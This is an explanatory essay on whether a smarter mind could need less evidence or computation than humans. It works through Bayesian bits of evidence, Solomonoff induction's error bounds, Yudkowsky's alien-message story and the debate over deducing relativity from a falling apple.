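# Could a more capable mind reach the same conclusions with less evidence or less computation?

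## What counts as evidence, and what counts as computation

Writers on intelligence have made two separate claims about how far a mind could improve on ours. The evidence claim is that a better reasoner could reach the same conclusions as people from far fewer observations. The hardware claim is that a well-designed mind could match or exceed human ability with less computation than a human brain performs. Observations come from outside the mind, such as a dial reading, a photograph or a patient's temperature, and computation is the work the mind does on them. A doctor who diagnoses a rare disease from two symptoms, where colleagues would order ten tests, has used fewer observations, though she may have spent all night thinking about them. A pocket calculator needs no observations to multiply two ten-digit numbers, and it does so with a tiny fraction of the hardware in a human brain.

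Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, argues in his much-discussed short story *That Alien Message* (2008) that even Einstein came nowhere near making efficient use of what he had seen. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI safety and the brain, concludes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that one retail gaming graphics card would probably be enough to run a human-level mind at human speed. The claim about evidence could be true and the claim about hardware false, or the reverse. Explaining how requires a way to measure evidence and a way to measure computation.

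### Updating on evidence

A hypothesis is a statement about the world that may turn out true or false. In the Bayesian account of reasoning, a reasoner starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before seeing the data in question, and ends with a posterior, the probabilities it gives them afterwards. The likelihood connects the two. Easwaran (2011), in *Bayesianism II*, warns that the word is confusing: people speak of the likelihood "of the hypothesis", but the quantity is the probability of the data on the assumption that the hypothesis is true. The rule for updating is short when one writes it in odds:

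posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the data if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the data if it is false)

Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page from an online mathematics reference, gives the example of a traveller working out which of two friends, Andrew or Betty, has come to the airport. At first either is equally likely, so the odds on Betty are 1:1. The traveller then sees that a blue car is already there and hears its driver honk. Betty is half as likely as Andrew to take the blue car, four times as likely to honk, and twice as likely to have arrived already. If none of these habits depends on the others, the traveller can multiply the odds by ½ × 4 × 2 = 4. The odds on Betty are now 4:1, a probability of 80%.

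A prior can outweigh evidence that looks very strong. In another of Arbital's illustrations, about 1 blood donor in 100,000 has HIV, and a positive screening test is about 500 times more likely in an infected donor than in a healthy one. The odds that a donor who tests positive carries the virus are still only about 1:200.

Philosophers have long disagreed about where priors should come from, a dispute the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls "the problem of the priors". Suppose someone has seen a hundred ravens, all black. The rules of updating do not settle whether she should now be more confident that the next one will be black, because some consistent priors would make her less confident. Subjective Bayesians accept any consistent prior. Objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, which they take to mean, roughly, spreading probability evenly unless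 there is a reason not to. This complicates the claim that a more capable mind could need less evidence, because two reasoners can need very different amounts of data to reach the same belief without either having made a mistake.

### Bits of evidence

Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so evidence can be measured in units. Alan Turing used such a unit for codebreaking in 1940 and 1941. His statistical assistant, I. J. Good (1979), recalls in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* that Turing named it the ban, after Banbury, the town where the codebreakers' scoring sheets were printed. Good thought a tenth of a ban was about the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive intuitively. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and one bit of evidence for a hypothesis doubles its odds against its rivals. The traveller at the airport had one bit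 against Betty from the blue car, two for her from the horn and one for her from the early arrival, a net two bits in her favour.

If 100 million hypotheses are equally probable at the start and exactly one is true, the odds on the true one are 1 to 99,999,999. Each bit of evidence for it doubles those odds, so making them even takes 26.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 100 million). With 27 bits, the true hypothesis has a probability of about 57%, a little more than all its rivals combined. Twenty bits, from a test that roughly one wrong hypothesis in a million would pass, isn't enough to identify the true one, because about 95 wrong hypotheses would also pass.

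Most of the evidence needed for a confident conclusion goes into finding the right candidate, and only the last few bits go into being sure of it. In *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a lottery with 131,115,985 possible tickets and a set of boxes that test them. Each box always beeps for the winning ticket and beeps for a quarter of the losing ones, so a beep provides two bits of evidence. A ticket that makes 14 boxes beep, for a total of 28 bits, has 2:1 odds of being the winner. If it also makes three more boxes beep, the chance of error falls below 1%.

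Bits of evidence differ from bits of storage. A photograph may fill millions of bits of storage and provide no evidence for one theory over another, because both predict the same picture. There is also an upper limit. *That Alien Message* states that one more binary digit of data cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability. A surprising digit can remove more, but surprising digits are by definition rare.

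In *Less Evidence is Better* (University of Pittsburgh, 2015), John Norton describes a guessing game that the philosopher Agnes Bolinska used in a talk. A player must find a number from 1 to 128 by asking yes-or-no questions. Asking "is it 1?", then "is it 2?", and so on takes about 64 questions on average, because such a question initially yields only 0.066 bits of information. A player who halves the candidates each time gets a full bit from every answer and finishes in seven questions. The halving player has better sample efficiency, meaning how few observations a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. No player can be sure of finishing in fewer than seven, so seven answers are the game's information limit, the least data from which any reasoner, however powerful, could settle the question. Unlike someone studying a fixed recording, the player can also choose what to observe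 next.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that he uses "bit" for two quantities, which Good distinguishes. Weight of evidence compares the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true with their probability if it is false. Amount of information compares the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true with their overall probability. In the guessing game, the seventh answer carries one bit of information but infinite weight of evidence, because it rules out the only remaining alternative. For one hypothesis among millions, the two measures hardly differ until the very end. Both give 27 as the number of whole bits needed, for certainty if the bits measure information and for slightly better than even odds if they measure weight of evidence.

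### Operations, training and running

Computation has a rougher unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The name is short for "floating-point operation", after the format in which computers usually store numbers with a fractional part. The EU's AI Act defines it as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the definition. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed each second. The gaming card in Byrnes's essay can reach about 83 trillion FLOP/s.

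One commenter on the essay objected that the card reaches that speed only on dense matrix arithmetic, and that when imitating a brain it would spend most of its time waiting for data from memory. So two machines with the same FLOP/s may not run a mind equally well.

It also matters whether one is counting the computation used for training or for running. Training turns a raw learner into a competent mind, and is measured as a total, in FLOP. Running is the computation the competent mind then does in order to think, and is measured as a rate, in FLOP/s. A mind that runs on one graphics card might have needed a warehouse of them to train. The nearest human counterpart to training is growing up. The same commenter guessed that the language areas of a human brain do the equivalent of 10¹³ FLOP/s, multiplied that by a billion seconds (about 32 years), and got 10²² FLOP for raising them. The commenter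 compared this with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Byrnes replied that, except in one section, he had been writing about using a human-level AI, not training one from scratch, so the two were partly discussing different kinds of computation.

"Efficient" is ambiguous for similar reasons. It can mean using fewer observations, less thinking time, less hardware or less energy, and saving on one may require much more of another. Suppose a problem takes 10¹⁸ FLOP. One machine running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s needs a little under three hours. A hundred such machines need 100 seconds if the work divides evenly. The thinking time falls a hundredfold and the amount of hardware rises a hundredfold, but the amount of computation stays the same. Byrnes points out that a chip could use a thousand times the brain's 20 watts for the same calculations and still cost only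 about $2 an hour in electricity, so a machine that wastes a lot of energy might still be practical. In *That Alien Message*, a whole civilisation of scientists gets one small picture from the sky every ten years and spends the decade in between studying it, so it is efficient only in its use of observations.

### What the learner already knew

Saying that a learner needed "less evidence" means little unless we know what the learner started with. A child who has seen one giraffe can recognise the next, but she also draws on years of looking at animals and on a visual system she inherited.

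Bayesian updating makes the difficulty precise, because the posterior from yesterday's data is the prior for today's. In the earlier example of 100 million hypotheses, a learner who starts from nothing needs 27 bits to identify the true one. A learner who already has 25 bits from earlier experience gives the true hypothesis a probability of about one in four, and needs only two more. Someone who saw only those last two bits arrive would think the second learner far more capable, though both learners have used 27 bits.

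Norton describes a similar case from science, Bolinska's example of the search for a molecule's structure. Rules about how atoms can fit together in space eliminate wrong structures far more effectively than X-ray images do, partly because the images can be interpreted in more than one way. A chemist who relies on the rules needs less evidence about this molecule. But the rules rest on earlier work with other molecules, and whether to count that work as part of the evidence depends on what one is trying to find out.

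It is harder to measure how much evidence a person inherits. In a published 2021 conversation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo observed, and Yudkowsky agreed, that the genome is a bottleneck, so each person has to relearn what their parents knew about the world. This suggests that people acquire most of their factual knowledge within their lifetime. But genes also build a brain that is good at learning, which natural selection shaped over many generations. There is no agreed way to convert that history into a number of observations.

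If a reasoner's head start comes from earlier data, whether its own or its ancestors', it has only collected its evidence sooner. A reasoner needs less evidence overall when its head start owes nothing to data, as with a general preference for simple hypotheses, or when it gets more out of the same data. Solomonoff induction, an idealised and uncomputable method of prediction, takes that preference for simplicity to its limit. A clean test would give two reasoners the same background and the same observations and compare how far each gets. Comparisons between people and machines seldom come close to that.

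### Why the claims can conflict

Extracting all the information from an observation usually means checking it against every remaining hypothesis, and the number of hypotheses grows much faster than the amount of evidence needed to choose among them. Suppose a theory consists of 100 independent yes-or-no choices. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such theories, about 10³⁰, and 100 bits of evidence, which could be a very small amount of data, are enough to pick one out. But a machine with the speed of Byrnes's gaming card, spending a single operation on each theory, would need about 480 million years to go through the list once. A cleverer method may avoid the list, for instance by testing the choices one at a time, but many problems can't be split up that way. LessWrong's *Amount of Evidence* says that the exact calculation is usually intractable in practice. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine infinite computing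 power when he describes the most that anyone could extract from data.

A learner can save computation by considering only a few hypotheses or following a rule of thumb, but it may then miss much of what each example could teach it and so need more examples. The commenter who compared the brain with GPT-3 suspected a tradeoff of this kind, with the brain giving up some efficiency in computation to gain efficiency in data. The commenter's own figures don't show this tradeoff, since they put the brain ahead on both. A better method can sometimes reduce both the evidence and the computation needed, and how often it does depends on the problem.

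Yudkowsky thinks better reasoning could replace most of the observations people rely on. The blogger titotal (2023), in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, answers that a few frames of video could not lead even a superintelligence to Einstein's theory, because simpler theories fit them just as well. Philosophers use the term underdetermination for cases where incompatible theories fit the available evidence equally well. Byrnes and his critics disagree about how little hardware a mind could run on. Researchers in bounded rationality study how a mind with limited time, memory and computation should reason, and how real minds do. They hold that a sensible reasoner will sometimes choose to think less because thinking uses up these resources.

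## The case that better reasoning can replace most evidence

In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington led expeditions to Brazil and the island of Príncipe to test general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, during a solar eclipse. A journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations didn't match the theory. "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord," he replied. "The theory is correct." Yudkowsky defends that answer in *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007). He argues that Einstein must already have had a great deal of evidence to come up with the right equations.

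### The evidence it takes to think of a theory

Yudkowsky thinks scientists need most of their evidence before they have a hunch, although people often picture it coming from the test afterward. Picking the true hypothesis out of 100 million takes 27 bits of evidence, whether someone does it deliberately or unconsciously.

He then asks how likely it is that Einstein had only just enough evidence to find his theory. Suppose 29.3 bits of evidence would bring general relativity to even odds. A physicist with 29.5 bits would think the theory only slightly more likely to be true than false, and one with 36 bits would be 99% sure of it. Those amounts differ by less than seven bits, and the evidence gathered by someone who has read and thought about physics for years is unlikely to fall between them. If Einstein had enough evidence to find the theory, he probably had enough to be nearly certain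 of it before Eddington set out to test it.

Human brains don't process information perfectly, so Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein probably had far more evidence than a perfect reasoner would have needed to reach the same theory with the same confidence.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists who think they have the right theory are wrong, so Einstein could just have been lucky. Yudkowsky answered that Einstein had already been "lucky" once, and that he would have needed a lot of evidence to have even a remote chance of being right. The arithmetic mostly supports Yudkowsky, because if a hundred theorists guessed blindly among 100 million hypotheses, the chance that any of them would pick the right one is one in a million.

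A milder form of Hanson's objection survives, though. If each of the hundred theorists had 20 bits of evidence, each would be left with about 96 candidates. If each then backed one at random, on average one theorist would be right. We would remember him, even though he had no better reason for confidence than the other 99. Of the roughly 27 bits needed to find the theory, 20 would have come from evidence and seven from luck.

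Yudkowsky also assumes that a theory comes to mind only when the evidence has ruled out nearly all the alternatives. In a LessWrong discussion of his essay, *[SEQ RERUN] Einstein's Arrogance* (MinibearRex, 2011), a commenter called JoshuaZ offered cases where this fails. Early chemists had two explanations of burning. Either the burning object released a substance called phlogiston into the air, or it took something from the air, which we now call oxygen. Both explained why a candle goes out in a small closed space, and JoshuaZ thought that a good Bayesian in 1680 should arguably have preferred phlogiston. Chemists had to weigh substances carefully, including gases, to show that this was wrong. Physicists today have many theories of dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies, and have been slowly eliminating them by experiment.

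Another commenter, lessdazed, gave the best reply. If physicists need only about three more bits to settle a question and have been using their data inefficiently, then thinking better about the same data should settle it as surely as collecting a lot of new data would. JoshuaZ replied that a mind might suspect that neutrinos, which barely interact with anything, have mass. But it could not find out until it had evidence that they oscillate, that is, change from one type into another as they travel. The two commenters agree that better thinking extracts more from the same records, but disagree about how often those records already contain the missing bits. In the case of burning, the records available in 1680 seem not to have contained them, because nobody had yet done the weighing.

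### A message from the stars

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* describes a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, instead of one in a million. One night, stars around the galaxy begin to change brightness, one every second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. The changes reach Earth in strict sequence, so people record them as a string of bits.

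Within 96 bits they can tell that the message is repetitive. When they split it into groups of 32, the second group differs from the first in only 7 places, where two random groups would differ in about 16. After about five hours, at the 16,385th bit, the whole pattern roughly starts to repeat. Since 16,384 is 512 × 32, they arrange the groups in rows of 512, and each group resembles its neighbours above and below as well as those beside it. The grid looks like a picture, with four numbers in each cell that might be colours. But cells resemble their neighbours beside them more closely than those above and below, which an ordinary flat picture would not explain. The stars stop flickering after 256 rows, which take around a month and a half to arrive. The grid then contains 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte.

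After years of work on this one grid, the researchers have two main theories. The first is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. The second is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. To guard against theories that merely fit the picture they already have, the researchers occasionally show the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the data and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

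Ten years after the first grid, a second one arrives. Its first 128 bits are enough to show that it fits small movements of the objects in the five-dimensional space, and that it looks nothing like the next step of the leading automata. Physicists can now work on how the objects move. A third grid, ten years later, contains information about how the movements are changing, and the physicists have to make major revisions to their equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as they expect. By then they have received about 29 million bits, less than four megabytes, and have worked out much of the physics of another universe.

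The sequence of grids follows the way a law of motion shows up in pictures. One picture gives positions, two give velocities, and three give accelerations. Newton's laws relate force to acceleration, so a viewer would need at least three frames to see such a law at work. This is presumably why the story's best-known sentence mentions a third frame. Yudkowsky writes that by the third frame of a falling apple, a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis—perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", since Newtonian mechanics might rank above it. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends under its own weight.

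Yudkowsky's reasons for believing this are mostly about mathematics. Bernhard Riemann invented the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein needed it, and Yudkowsky thinks mathematicians would have invented calculus even if they had never seen a billiard ball speed up. A mind can work out many possible laws by thought alone, and then needs observations only to choose among them. He also thinks the physics of our universe is fairly simple in absolute terms, so a search that starts with simple laws should find the true ones early.

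The qualification about the dominant hypothesis matters because a mind that lists every simple theory in order will eventually reach general relativity without seeing an apple. The frames contribute something only if they raise the theory above most of its rivals. *Einstein's Arrogance* sets a higher standard, requiring the evidence to single out one theory. titotal's objection, that simpler theories would fit the frames just as well, concerns this gap between listing a theory and having evidence that favors it.

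The story is fiction, so it can illustrate the claim about evidence but can't confirm it. Yudkowsky decided that the alien physics would be discoverable and that the physicists' best guesses would turn out right. He also gave them an enormous amount of time. Late in the story, when people are secretly taking control of the aliens' world, about half a billion years pass on Earth for every three days of the aliens' time, a ratio of roughly 60 billion to one. The aliens find it hard to imagine how anyone could learn so much from so little evidence, but people managed it partly because they had so long to think.

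Yudkowsky repeated the claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of his reasons for fearing advanced AI. "Things much smarter than human would be able to learn from less evidence" than people require, he writes, and although there are theoretical limits, they "seem very high". His example is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying any human games. This shows that a learner can do without human teachers, but not that it can manage with fewer observations. AlphaZero had the exact rules of Go and could generate as many games as it needed, whereas nobody can generate new facts about gravity that way.

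### Solomonoff induction

When Yudkowsky says that the limits are high, he means the limits set by Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. In the story, Yudkowsky writes that nothing his imaginary civilisation does comes close to those limits. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives an unusually readable account of the method.

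Everything the learner has observed so far is written as one long string of bits, and the task is to predict the next bit. The hypotheses are computer programs. Any program whose output begins with the observed string is still in the running, and any program that gets a bit wrong is out. A program of length L bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, which is the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs that produce it:

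M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum counts only minimal programs, which would no longer produce x if bits were removed from the end, so padded copies of the same program aren't counted separately. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). This is ordinary Bayesian updating with 2⁻ᴸ as the prior.

Suppose the data so far are 010101 and only two programs remain. One is 20 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 30 bits long and prints 010101 followed by an endless run of 1s. (Real lengths would depend on the programming language.) The shorter program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, so the method gives a probability of about 99.9% that the next bit is 0. If the next bit turns out to be 1, that rules out the shorter program and leaves only the longer one.

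This prior is one answer to the dispute over where priors should come from. Rathmanner and Hutter derive the preference for short programs from a rule that treats all programs alike. Suppose every 1,000-bit string has the same probability. If the computer ignores whatever comes after the end of a program, a 20-bit program can be padded out to 1,000 bits in 2⁹⁸⁰ ways and a 30-bit program in only 2⁹⁷⁰ ways, so the shorter program gets 1,024 times as much probability. They see this as reconciling Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the facts with Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest.

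Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, and one more bit of evidence offsets the loss. So a theory that takes 29 bits to write down needs roughly 29 bits of evidence to become credible. Yudkowsky relies on the same equivalence in *Einstein's Arrogance*, where he says that the evidence needed to find a hypothesis is about equal to its complexity.

There is a limit to how many mistakes Solomonoff's method can make. The argument is easiest when the world is deterministic, so that some program produces the observations exactly. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest such program, called the Kolmogorov complexity of the observations. At each step the learner predicts whichever bit has more weight behind it. If the prediction is wrong, the programs that made it are eliminated, and they held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight was at most 1 to begin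 with, so after m mistakes it is at most 2⁻ᵐ. But the shortest correct program is never eliminated, so its weight of 2⁻ᴷ always remains. So 2⁻ᵐ can't be less than 2⁻ᴷ, which means the learner makes at most K mistakes, however long it goes on predicting. This resembles halving the candidates with every question in the guessing game, except that here the halving happens only when the learner is wrong.

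For a world with chance in it, the guarantee concerns probabilities. Suppose the true chance of a 0 on the next bit is 50% and the learner puts it at 60%. The error is 0.1 and the squared error is 0.01. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give Solomonoff's result as follows, where K is now the length of the shortest program for the true probabilities:

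total expected squared error, over all predictions for ever ≤ (ln 2 ÷ 2) × K ≈ 0.35 × K

Suppose a program of 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, describes the true process. A long paragraph of plain text is about the same size. The learner's total expected squared error is then at most about 2,770. If the process is deterministic, the learner would make at most 8,000 mistakes. One grid in Yudkowsky's story has more than four million bits, so if an 8,000-bit program produced the entire grid, the learner would get fewer than one bit in 500 wrong.

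### What the guarantee leaves open

Taken at face value, this guarantee strongly supports Yudkowsky. If the world is simple, an ideal learner makes few mistakes before it predicts almost perfectly, and no human scientist comes close to that standard. But the guarantee covers total error, while the claim about evidence is that a mind could reach a particular conclusion from few observations.

A total squared error of 2,770 allows about 277,000 predictions that are each off by 0.1. Those errors could all come at the start or be spread over centuries. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that such totals don't show how accurate any particular prediction will be. In their example, a Solomonoff predictor that has seen only black ravens is very slightly less sure that the next one will be black after 1,000,000 ravens than after 982,093. This is because a million is a simple number, and simple programs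 are more likely to change course at simple numbers. Confidence therefore need not grow steadily with the data.

They also consider a detailed image, with a complexity of about a million bits, that appears again and again. The guarantee for the whole sequence allows about a million errors, but nearly all the complexity is in the image itself. After seeing the image once, the learner should make very few errors, because it only has to learn that the image repeats. Similarly, the program that produces a video of an apple has to specify the leaves, the light and the camera noise as well as the law of gravity. The law might take a few thousand bits and the rest millions, so the guarantee allows many errors that have nothing to do with gravity.

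Newton's and Einstein's theories make almost identical predictions about a falling apple, so a learner that always used Newton's would accumulate almost no extra error. The guarantee is therefore compatible with a learner that watches apples indefinitely and never comes to favour relativity. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (2001) treats Solomonoff's result as the main justification for using Solomonoff's method on long sequences of low complexity, but three frames of video are a very short sequence of events, even though they may contain a lot of bits.

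The value of K also depends on the programming language. A commenter on *Einstein's Arrogance* remarked that the central equation of general relativity, G = 8πT, is extremely simple. Another replied that G and T take a full page to write out in more basic terms. Both were right, given the vocabulary each had in mind. To make the choice of language precise, computer scientists fix a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and measure lengths on it. If a translation program lets one machine imitate another, switching between them adds at most the length of that program to K. As Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, the number of mistakes on a deterministic sequence therefore changes only by a constant.

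When data are scarce, that constant can be most of the total. If the translation program were 20,000 bits long, the 8,000 mistakes in the earlier example could become 28,000. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe the extreme case, where even the shortest program for a sequence is longer than the data, so the learner has no guarantee of getting a single prediction right. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, records the usual defence that learners using different machines come to agree as they see more data. That defence is reasonable for a learner who will eventually have a lot of data, but it doesn't help much with the evidence claim, which is about learners who have only a little.

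Rathmanner and Hutter suggest giving the learner a large body of background knowledge first, perhaps all of science, so that the choice of language hardly matters. This would probably work, but the learner would then be starting with evidence that other people had gathered.

A bad choice of language can do more serious harm to a mind that chooses its own observations than to one that only predicts. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's method to decide how to act. They construct a prior under which the agent is convinced that departing from a certain routine will bring zero reward forever. As long as the routine offers even modest rewards, the agent never tries anything else and never learns that it was mistaken. No theorem limits this damage to a constant, as one does for pure prediction. Scientists choose their experiments, so in this respect they are more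 like AIXI than like a passive observer.

The last problem is that nobody can run Solomonoff induction. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them all, so no computer can work out the exact weights, however fast it is. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can achieve it. Searching every possible continuation of a chess game would give perfect play. No machine can do that, but a computer using a reduced version of the search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

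In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) worked out mathematically whether a cut-down version of Solomonoff's method keeps its guarantee. They consider predictors that come very close to the ideal one, with an average shortfall of η bits across all the worlds the ideal prior allows for. In the worst case, the extra error in a world of complexity K grows in proportion to η × 2ᴷ. If η is a thousandth of a bit and K is 30, that product is already about a million. If K is 8,000, it is too large to have any practical meaning. These failures occur in worlds so improbable under the prior that a predictor can do terribly in them and hardly affect its average. When Li and Teng weighted each world by its prior probability, the average extra error was only of the order of η.

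The average-case result supports Yudkowsky's position, since it means an imperfect reasoner can achieve most of the ideal one's performance in typical worlds. But the worst case still matters for scientific discovery. The theories people most want a superior mind to find are the ones that looked improbable to everyone beforehand, and an approximation of ideal reasoning could be poor in just those cases.

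### Einstein's lifetime of evidence

Einstein had much more than 29 bits of evidence to go on. One commenter on *Einstein's Arrogance* pointed out that he had been learning about the world since before he was born, with a brain that evolution had already adapted to it. Another thought that everyone has trillions of bits in their brain, so a minimum of 29 is meaningless if one counts everything a person knows. On this view, Einstein is a poor example of learning a lot from little evidence.

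The best reply is that Einstein's contemporaries had nearly all of this evidence too. They had spent their lives watching things fall, their brains had the same evolutionary history, and they could read the same physics journals. Shared evidence can't explain why he found the theory and they didn't. He may have reasoned better, started with a better sense of what a law of nature should look like, chosen a more promising problem, or been lucky. Either of the first two explanations would support the idea that a better mind can get further on the same evidence.

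The evidence claim also requires that a better reasoner could have reached the theory from far fewer observations. Much of Einstein's experience was surely unnecessary. Yudkowsky notes that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version. After the first few hundred falling objects, the next one teaches an observer almost nothing about gravity, so trillions of bits of experience might contain only a little evidence about any particular law. Precise measurements of light and the planets are harder to dismiss, because no amount of watching objects fall could have replaced them. How much evidence Einstein could have done without depends on which of these measurements he used between 1907 and 1915.

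## The case that reasoning runs out of evidence

Yudkowsky's sentence about the falling apple drew a long rebuttal from titotal, who has a PhD in computational physics and thinks the passage is wrong, or at least misleading. In titotal's reading, the passage makes two claims. The first is that a superintelligence that had seen only three frames of the apple would give a high probability to Newton's laws, including his law of gravity. The second is that a superintelligence that had seen one frame of the apple and one frame of grass would find general relativity fairly likely.

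On a weaker reading, the machine only comes up with Einstein's equations while playing with mathematics. titotal mentions this reading and sets it aside, because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce Newton's equations without deducing anything. Yudkowsky's phrases "dominant hypothesis" and "direct consideration" suggest that the frames are supposed to provide some of the evidence. Still, the second claim is a little stronger than Yudkowsky's original wording, in which the machine "might guess" relativity from the first frame.

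### What three frames can fix

The first frame rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly before the second frame, points near the middle of the red patch move further than points near its edge. Some markings vanish on one side and new ones appear on the other. None of this happens outside the patch. titotal accepts that a good reasoner could infer from this that the patch is a solid, three-dimensional object projected onto a flat picture. The third frame can show that the object is speeding up.

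Three frames can't show that the acceleration is constant, because some path of constant acceleration passes through any three positions. The fourth frame is the first that could contradict constant acceleration. After that, each new frame soon adds much less, and titotal asks what frame 2,001 could add to the first 2,000. More pixels don't necessarily help either. In a dark room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera records little more than a toy camera does.

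Newton's law of gravity goes well beyond a constant acceleration. Every mass attracts every other, and the force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. As an apple falls one metre, it gets slightly closer to the Earth's centre, so the pull on it grows. It ends up about 50 nanometres further down than it would under a constant pull. If the picture covers one metre with 1,000 pixels, the difference is one 20,000th of a pixel. Averaging repeated measurements would help in principle, but precision improves only with the square root of their number, so gaining a factor of 20,000 would take about 400 million independent measurements. Averaging would not remove the errors from air resistance and lens distortion.

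The attraction between two apples is even harder to see. Suppose they weigh 100 grams each and fall side by side, half a metre apart. In half a second, gravity draws each towards the other by about three trillionths of a metre, a small fraction of the width of an atom. A gentle breeze would push on each apple billions of times harder, going by titotal's estimate of its force. The push would not necessarily be random, since two apples close together change the flow of air between them. The camera records two objects falling in parallel, which on its face counts against the idea that masses attract.

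The machine can rescue that idea only by supposing that something outside the picture is about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in it, with a centre millions of times further away. One commenter on the essay thought this quite plausible, since any sensible mind would assume that the universe extends beyond the frame. But titotal lists explanations that need no such object. The camera might be on a steadily accelerating spaceship. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or attract things according to some hidden property like electric charge. Or perhaps objects speed up by nature until something stops them.

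General relativity would be even harder to infer, because near the Earth's surface its corrections to Newton's theory are about one part in a billion. The evidence that titotal thinks favoured it came from astronomy, and a webcam pointed at an apple would not detect it. Mercury's orbit was drifting by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory could explain, and starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about one two-thousandth of a degree.

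### Why the simpler law wins

When two theories predict the frames equally well, the frames don't change the odds between them, so the odds depend only on the prior. Suppose, for illustration, that a program for steady downward acceleration takes 50 bits and one for general relativity takes 500. The prior used in Solomonoff induction then favours the simpler law by 2⁴⁵⁰ to 1, or about 10¹³⁵ to 1.

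In the comments, titotal argued that a programmer simulating a falling apple would use neither Newton's theory nor relativity, because one line setting force equal to mass times a constant would be enough. A commenter objected that this confuses a theory that is easy to compute with one that is simple. The central equation of relativity is short, even though solving it on a computer is laborious, and a mind that had spent lifetimes on curved geometry might find it at least as natural as Newton's. The objection is partly right, since Solomonoff's prior penalises a program's length and ignores its running time. But the program has to output the observations, so the code that solves the equations counts towards its length too. Nobody in the exchange worked out how long the program for each theory would be.

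titotal then agreed that relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but pointed out that three pictures of an apple don't provide that knowledge. The commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim. By then they didn't disagree much about physics. Relativity is a natural idea to someone who already has strong evidence for special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time, but an extravagant one to a mind that has seen only an apple.

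Near the end of the essay, titotal reveals that the two pictures at the top, which readers have been studying for clues to relativity, are computer-generated. The apple comes from an animated video and the grass from a project in Blender, a 3D graphics program, and the code behind them includes neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Anyone who deduced relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about how they were made. A machine couldn't rule out that its own world was a similar simulation, whose makers had no reason to program more physics than it takes to simulate an apple.

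Several readers thought the trick proved less than it seemed to. One argument was that the people who made the simulated apple had seen real ones, so its shape reflects some real physics. Another was that a purely Newtonian world couldn't contain apples, grass or anyone to photograph them, because all of these depend on chemistry, which depends on physics that Newton didn't have. This second argument requires no further observations, but it does require a mind to work out which of the possible laws of physics would permit life, and nobody knows how much computation that would take.

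### What else the picture contains

A real photograph records much more than the path of an apple. Shadows show where the light comes from. A lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, which leaves coloured fringes along edges. A mind might guess from these fringes that the picture's three colour channels measure the same kind of thing at different wavelengths. One commenter hoped a mind could work from there to the spectrum of a hot, glowing body, a puzzle that led physicists to quantum theory. titotal replied that a webcam records only three totals at each point, through filters the machine knows nothing about, and that nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from three numbers. Another commenter added that even a good consumer camera would lose such fine detail in the noise.

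In a separate online argument about the apple, a commenter described how a patient alien might start with only the raw file. If the file has 1,572,864 bytes, and the values nearly repeat every three bytes and again every 1,024 triplets, it is probably a grid of 1,024 by 512 cells with three values in each. The alien then tries short programs until it finds one that renders a red ball, a green plane, a blue plane and a bright lamp, viewed from a point in three-dimensional space. This program reproduces the grid better for its length than any program that draws a flat picture.

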